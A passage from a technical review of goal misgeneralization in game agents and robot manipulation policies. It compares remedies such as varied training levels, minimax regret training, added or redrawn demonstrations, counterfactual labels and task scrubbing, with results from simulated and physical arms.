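| Gerigk and colleagues | Access to the image or the instruction at one layer | Only the internal state | The cue and the instruction compete over the choice of task |
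| Chen and colleagues | The whole state that the movement component reads | The simulated arm, towards another object in over half of runs | The state helps select where the arm goes |

The maze edit comes closest to showing that a network represents a goal, because it changed little besides the mouse's destination, and the mouse could still navigate. Replacing a robot policy's whole state is much cruder. It changed the arm's direction but also left it unable to finish any task, so it can't show that the policy has a target separate from its skill. The knockouts are more selective, but they measure an internal comparison between two tasks rather than movement.

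For robots, the evidence for an internal goal is weaker than the behavioural evidence for goal misgeneralization, and it comes mostly from simulation. The main exception is the physical replay by Grant and colleagues, but its results fit a robot following a memorized path better than one pursuing a target object.

A more informative experiment would combine the methods by replacing only the instruction's part of the state on a physical arm, keeping the live images, and moving the new target by 10 cm. If the arm followed the target and picked it up, the representation would be selecting an object and using the arm's existing skills to act on it. Moving smoothly to the old position instead would mean that the arm was aiming for a location rather than the object.

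## Whether the remedies found in games work on robots

If the same remedy works on both game agents and robots, their failures may have a common cause. But varying the training data also improves motor skill, so a robot can succeed more often afterward even if it was never pursuing a wrong goal. To judge a remedy, it helps to know which target the robot went for as well as how often it succeeded.

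### Moving the coin and the cheese

Langosco and colleagues trained more CoinRun agents, this time placing the coin at a random spot in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of the levels greatly reduced the failure, and doing it in more levels reduced it further. The original training levels had already differed in layout, obstacles and enemies, but this variety had not helped because the coin was always at the right-hand end.

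The cheese maze was harder to fix. Langosco and colleagues gradually widened the region around the top right corner where the cheese could appear. Agents did better on fully random mazes as the region grew, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, since the cheese was no longer always in the corner.

One possible explanation is that the exceptions in the maze were milder. A randomly placed coin may lie far from the end of the level, so an agent that runs past it loses the whole reward. If the cheese is two squares from the corner, a mouse heading for the corner will pass close by and may find it. If so, a few extreme exceptions could teach an agent more than many mild ones, although the two games also differ in other ways.

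Shah and colleagues fixed a different game agent by lengthening its training episodes. The agent had to collect apples and avoid monsters, and it could pick up shields that destroyed monsters. In 25-step episodes, monsters were almost always present, so collecting shields was nearly always sensible. When the agent ran for 200 steps, it kept collecting shields after most of the monsters were gone, so it collected fewer apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced the later, safer part of the game and behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200 steps.

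### Searching for the levels that matter

To move the coin, the experimenters had to know that its position was the problem. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proposes a training method that doesn't need this knowledge. It relies on regret, the gap between the best return that any policy could get on a level and the return that the current policy gets:

G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

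Here θ is a level and V is the expected return. Ordinary training maximizes the average return over a fixed mix of levels. Minimax regret training looks for the policy that does best against an adversary, which chooses the mix of levels Λ to make the regret as large as possible:

min_π max_Λ G(π; Λ)

When the cheese is rarely outside the corner, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses too little reward on average for ordinary training to correct it reliably. But an adversary can choose only levels where the cheese is elsewhere, and the mouse may lose the whole reward on those levels.

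This provably works when the policy can see the whole level. Some policy is then optimal on every level, so its regret is zero everywhere. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of this minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε on any mix of levels, including those it runs on after training.

The researchers tested two practical approximations in grid worlds. Prioritized level replay estimates the regret on sampled levels and keeps those with the highest estimates for more practice. ACCEL also makes small random edits to the levels it keeps. In the cheese maze, ordinary training needed displaced cheese in about 10% of levels to avoid the failure, while 1% was enough for both methods. ACCEL did best when an algorithm solved each level to find the exact regret. With exact regret, it avoided the failure in all three test environments, even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished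 the proxy from the goal.

A solver like this is rarely available. Without one, the methods estimated the best possible return on a level as the highest return seen there so far. This worked badly in keys and chests, where the policy seldom got a high return by luck on the levels that mattered, so the estimated regret was too low. Ordinary training did better than ACCEL there. The adversary also could not help if no training level separated the proxy from the goal, unless its edits could create one.

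Robots would add another difficulty, because high regret can result from either a wrong goal or a lack of skill. Movement in a grid world takes no motor skill, but a robot arm that keeps dropping the right cup has high regret even though its goal is correct. The adversary might then concentrate on scenes where grasping is difficult and rarely choose those that reveal a wrong goal. The method also needs a reward that is correct in unusual situations, and a VLA trained only on demonstrations has no reward.

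### Adding the missing combinations on physical arms

Xing and colleagues' PIPER arm had learned to move a bag of tissues when it saw the left camera's view and a bag of snacks when it saw the right camera's. They tried a remedy much like the random coins, adding demonstrations of a third task, putting paper in a basket, recorded from both cameras. The shortcut degree fell from 0.6 to 0, and success with swapped cameras rose from 0.2 to 0.75.

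The added recordings still never showed the tissues task from the right or the snacks task from the left. If the third task made up half of the demonstrations, the normalized mutual information between task and camera would fall from 1 to 0.4, which is still a substantial correlation. But each camera now showed two tasks, so the policy had to use the instruction or the objects to tell them apart. The result is in one respect more impressive than the one in CoinRun, because the levels added there were of the same kind as the test levels.

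The treated policy also had more demonstrations, which might have helped by itself. But Xing and colleagues got a similar though smaller improvement without recording new demonstrations. They used an image generator to redraw each recording from the other camera's position, which reduced the shortcut degree to 0.15 and raised success to 0.55. In the experiment with the banana and the watermelon, they digitally swapped the objects between the recorded scenes, and the shortcut degree fell from 0.8 to about 0.25. These scores are based on which task the arm attempted, so they are direct evidence that breaking a correlation can change a robot's target.

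Chen and colleagues kept the number of demonstrations fixed. They had trained a UR5e arm on 400 demonstrations of a single layout, and now trained new policies on 400 demonstrations spread over four layouts. The same instruction required a different reach in each layout, so the policy couldn't choose a movement from the words alone. For one of the new policies they also paired the demonstrations, so that each training update added together the errors on two demonstrations with the same instruction and different layouts:

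L = L(s, ℓ, a) + L(s′, ℓ, a′)

Here s and s′ are the two scenes, ℓ is the shared instruction, and a and a′ are the two correct movements.

| Condition on the physical UR5e | One layout | Four layouts | Four layouts, paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar arrangement | 40/40 | 37/40 | 37/40 |
| Objects and box in new positions | 3/40 | 30/40 | 35/40 |
| Unfamiliar can in new positions | 0/10 | 8/10 | 8/10 |
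| Coke can and coffee can swapped | 4/20 | 12/14 | 20/20 |

For the swapped cans, the researchers trained separate versions of the treated policies, leaving out a layout that overlapped with the test. Most of the improvement came from the varied layouts, and the difference between 30 and 35 successes could easily be chance. In simulation, where they averaged over three training runs, varied data raised π0.5's success with swapped positions from 36% to 56%, and pairing raised it to 59%.

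The UR5e results are still weak evidence about goals. The extra layouts may just have taught the robot to reach the new positions, and Chen and colleagues published only success rates, even for the swapped cans.

In their simulated trials, the share in which π0.5 fell back on familiar behaviour dropped from 69% to 47%, although the researchers had also fine-tuned different parts of the network in the treated policy than in the untreated one. When they named a new destination for a bowl, the untreated policy still put it in the old place in 29 of 30 trials, and the treated policy did so in only 3. But when they named a different object, both policies still picked up the bowl, so the treatment had removed one proxy and left another. The added scenes had moved the destinations around, while every training instruction in that group of tasks still involved the bowl.

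A model that abandoned the old task didn't necessarily succeed at the new one. In a broader test on the same group of tasks, success with newly requested tasks was about 22% with or without the added data. The remedy was also less effective for GR00T-N1.7, whose average success with swapped positions rose from about 1% to 20% at best.

### Variety that doesn't help

More variety can make a policy worse if the variation is correlated with the task, as happened when Xing and colleagues gave each simulated task its own viewpoint. The policy must also be able to identify from the image which action a new scene requires. Chen and colleagues first tried mirroring some simulated scenes from front to back. This changed the correct movement but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image, so the policy had to learn different movements for scenes that looked similar. Success on familiar tasks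 fell from 94% to 24%. Mirroring the scenes from left to right, or also shifting the objects, made the difference visible and restored performance.

### Repairs that use existing recordings

Recording new demonstrations is slow, so several groups have tried to get more out of the ones they have. Glossop and colleagues added "counterfactual labels" to recordings of robots driving. At points where a robot could have done something else, a vision-language model proposed another instruction, such as "turn right at the orange table", and a simple command, such as "turn right". A smaller policy, trained to follow simple commands, then generated the next eight steps. The resulting data paired the same view with different instructions and actions.

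The researchers produced 86,000 such endings without driving a robot. Human judges found only about 70% of the new instructions accurate, but the treated policy's success rate in physical navigation was 27 percentage points higher than the untreated policy's. On a physical arm with distracting objects on the table, the same method roughly doubled the success rate. The untreated navigation policy could already drive well, so the most likely explanation is better use of the instruction, although these are again success rates, which don't directly show why a policy fails.

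The alternative endings contain no new images, so the policy never learns what it would see after taking the other route. Glossop and colleagues suggest this is one reason the treated robot often failed to return to its task after avoiding a person. In six hallway tasks, its success rate fell from 63% to about 40% when somebody walked in front of it.

In the bookshelf experiment, the researchers instead removed demonstrations to weaken the link between the white background and the horizontal pull. *CUPID* reports 84% success after this rebalancing, whereas two other ways of choosing demonstrations brought almost no improvement. Both of these methods favoured demonstrations with more uniform movements, which happened to be the horizontal pulls.

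Gerigk and colleagues left the data alone and changed the training instead. Their method, task scrubbing, adds a small classifier that tries to identify the task from the policy's visual features. The training algorithm improves the classifier while adjusting the visual part of the policy to make the classifier fail. The total loss is

L = L_action + w · L_task

where L_action is the error in the predicted movements, L_task is the classifier's error, and w sets the strength of the treatment. The visual part receives the classifier's training signal with its sign reversed, so it learns to increase L_task. Its features keep shifting during training, which makes them an unreliable guide to the task, and the policy comes to depend more on the instruction.

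On the physical ALOHA robot, the treatment almost eliminated the shortcut:

| Planted cue | Model | Success in crossed trials | Followed the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup colour | SmolVLA | 77.5% → 95% | 0% → 2.5% |
| Cup colour | SmolVLA-V1 | 57.5% → 87.5% | 17.5% → 0% |
| Cup colour and background | SmolVLA | 47.5% → 92.5% | 27.5% → 0% |
| Cup colour and background | SmolVLA-V1 | 0% → 100% | 100% → 0% |

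Success in familiar trials stayed at 90% or higher. Each figure comes from one trained policy and 40 trials, but the change in the bottom row is far too large to be explained by chance variation between trials.

The simulated results were less consistent. In the camera-angle test, π0's shortcut rate fell from 99% to 0%, and its success in crossed trials rose from 0% to 48%. The treatment worked for π0.5 in only two of three training runs. The policy from the third run still followed the cue in about 90% of crossed trials. Average success in familiar trials fell from 66% to 45%.

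Task scrubbing had its most surprising effect on SmolVLA, raising its success rate in crossed trials from 10% to 73% without any new demonstrations. SmolVLA had never followed the camera angle, and its earlier failures had looked like a lack of skill at handling the bowl from an unfamiliar viewpoint. But the existing recordings contained enough information to learn the skill, and ordinary training had failed to use it. A conflict between image and instruction may therefore cause failures that look like a lack of skill, in which case shortcut rates understate the harm done by a misleading cue.

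### What the designer has to know, and what it costs

| Remedy | What the designer needs | New demonstrations or recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Random coins, wider cheese region | Knowledge of the proxy | None, the game generates the levels |
| Minimax regret | A correct reward and levels that separate proxy from goal | None |
| Third task seen from both cameras | Knowledge of the proxy | Yes |
| Redrawn views, swapped objects | Knowledge of the proxy | None |
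| Several layouts | A choice of which features to vary | The same number, with more setting up |
| Counterfactual labels | A model that can propose other actions for a scene | None |
| Rebalanced demonstrations | Trials in which the proxy causes failures | None, but the robot must run the trials |
| Task scrubbing | Task labels and a suitable strength w | None |

Task scrubbing depends more on knowing the cue than the table suggests. Gerigk and colleagues chose w by checking how the policy did in crossed trials, and the best value in the camera-angle test ranged from 0.5 for π0 to 12 for MiniVLA. A developer who doesn't know which cue to swap can't run that check, and the researchers say choosing w from familiar trials alone is an unsolved problem. Encouragingly, the two models on the physical robot did well with the values chosen in simulation, even though the cues were different.

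The 2% figure from CoinRun is a poor guide to how many exceptions a robot needs. Two percent of 100,000 levels is about 2,000 levels, which a program can generate with almost no effort, while 2% of 400 demonstrations is eight. Fang and colleagues' arm still usually took the middle cup when about 9% of its demonstrations showed other cups.

The UR5e experiment shows that varying the scene on hardware doesn't have to take more demonstrations, but somebody has to rearrange the scene. Five features with two values each give 32 combinations, so the work grows quickly if the designer wants to vary everything. The third task on the PIPER arm suggests that a dataset doesn't need every combination. Xing and colleagues recommend holding fixed the features that are unimportant or hard to vary and systematically varying the rest. The policy can't use a fixed feature to tell which task it is meant to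 do, but it may no longer be able to do the task if that feature later changes.

### Whether a common remedy means a common cause

Variation helped in both games and robots when it made the proxy and the goal require different actions. Variety alone often failed. Training on a vast supply of CoinRun levels left the proxy intact, as did adding viewpoints that varied with the task. When Chen and colleagues increased the number of ordinary demonstrations in simulation from a quarter of the dataset to all of it, success on counterfactual changes stayed at least 34 points below success on the original tasks. These results don't fit well with the sceptical view that the remedies work in both settings simply because varied data help almost every learning system.

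That is good evidence for a common cause in the training data, which fit both the proxy and the goal. For the physical arms, the evidence is strongest where researchers recorded which target the arm tried to reach, as in the PIPER and ALOHA experiments. For the UR5e, training one policy on each of two sets of 400 demonstrations could help show whether failures come from the wrong goal or poor motor skill. Both sets would cover the same positions, but only the second would include demonstrations with the Coke can and the coffee can swapped. If both policies learned to reach every position and only the second picked the right can after a swap, better motor skill couldn't explain the difference.

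In both games and robots, the proxy correlates with the goal in the training data, but this doesn't explain why a network learns the proxy when the goal would fit equally well. Task scrubbing can make a VLA rely on its instruction, but the CoinRun agent received no instruction. Before treatment, SmolVLA and SmolVLA-V1 responded differently to the same misleading demonstrations, so their failures depended on the models as well as the data. Breaking the correlation can work in both games and robots even if the networks learned the proxy for different reasons.
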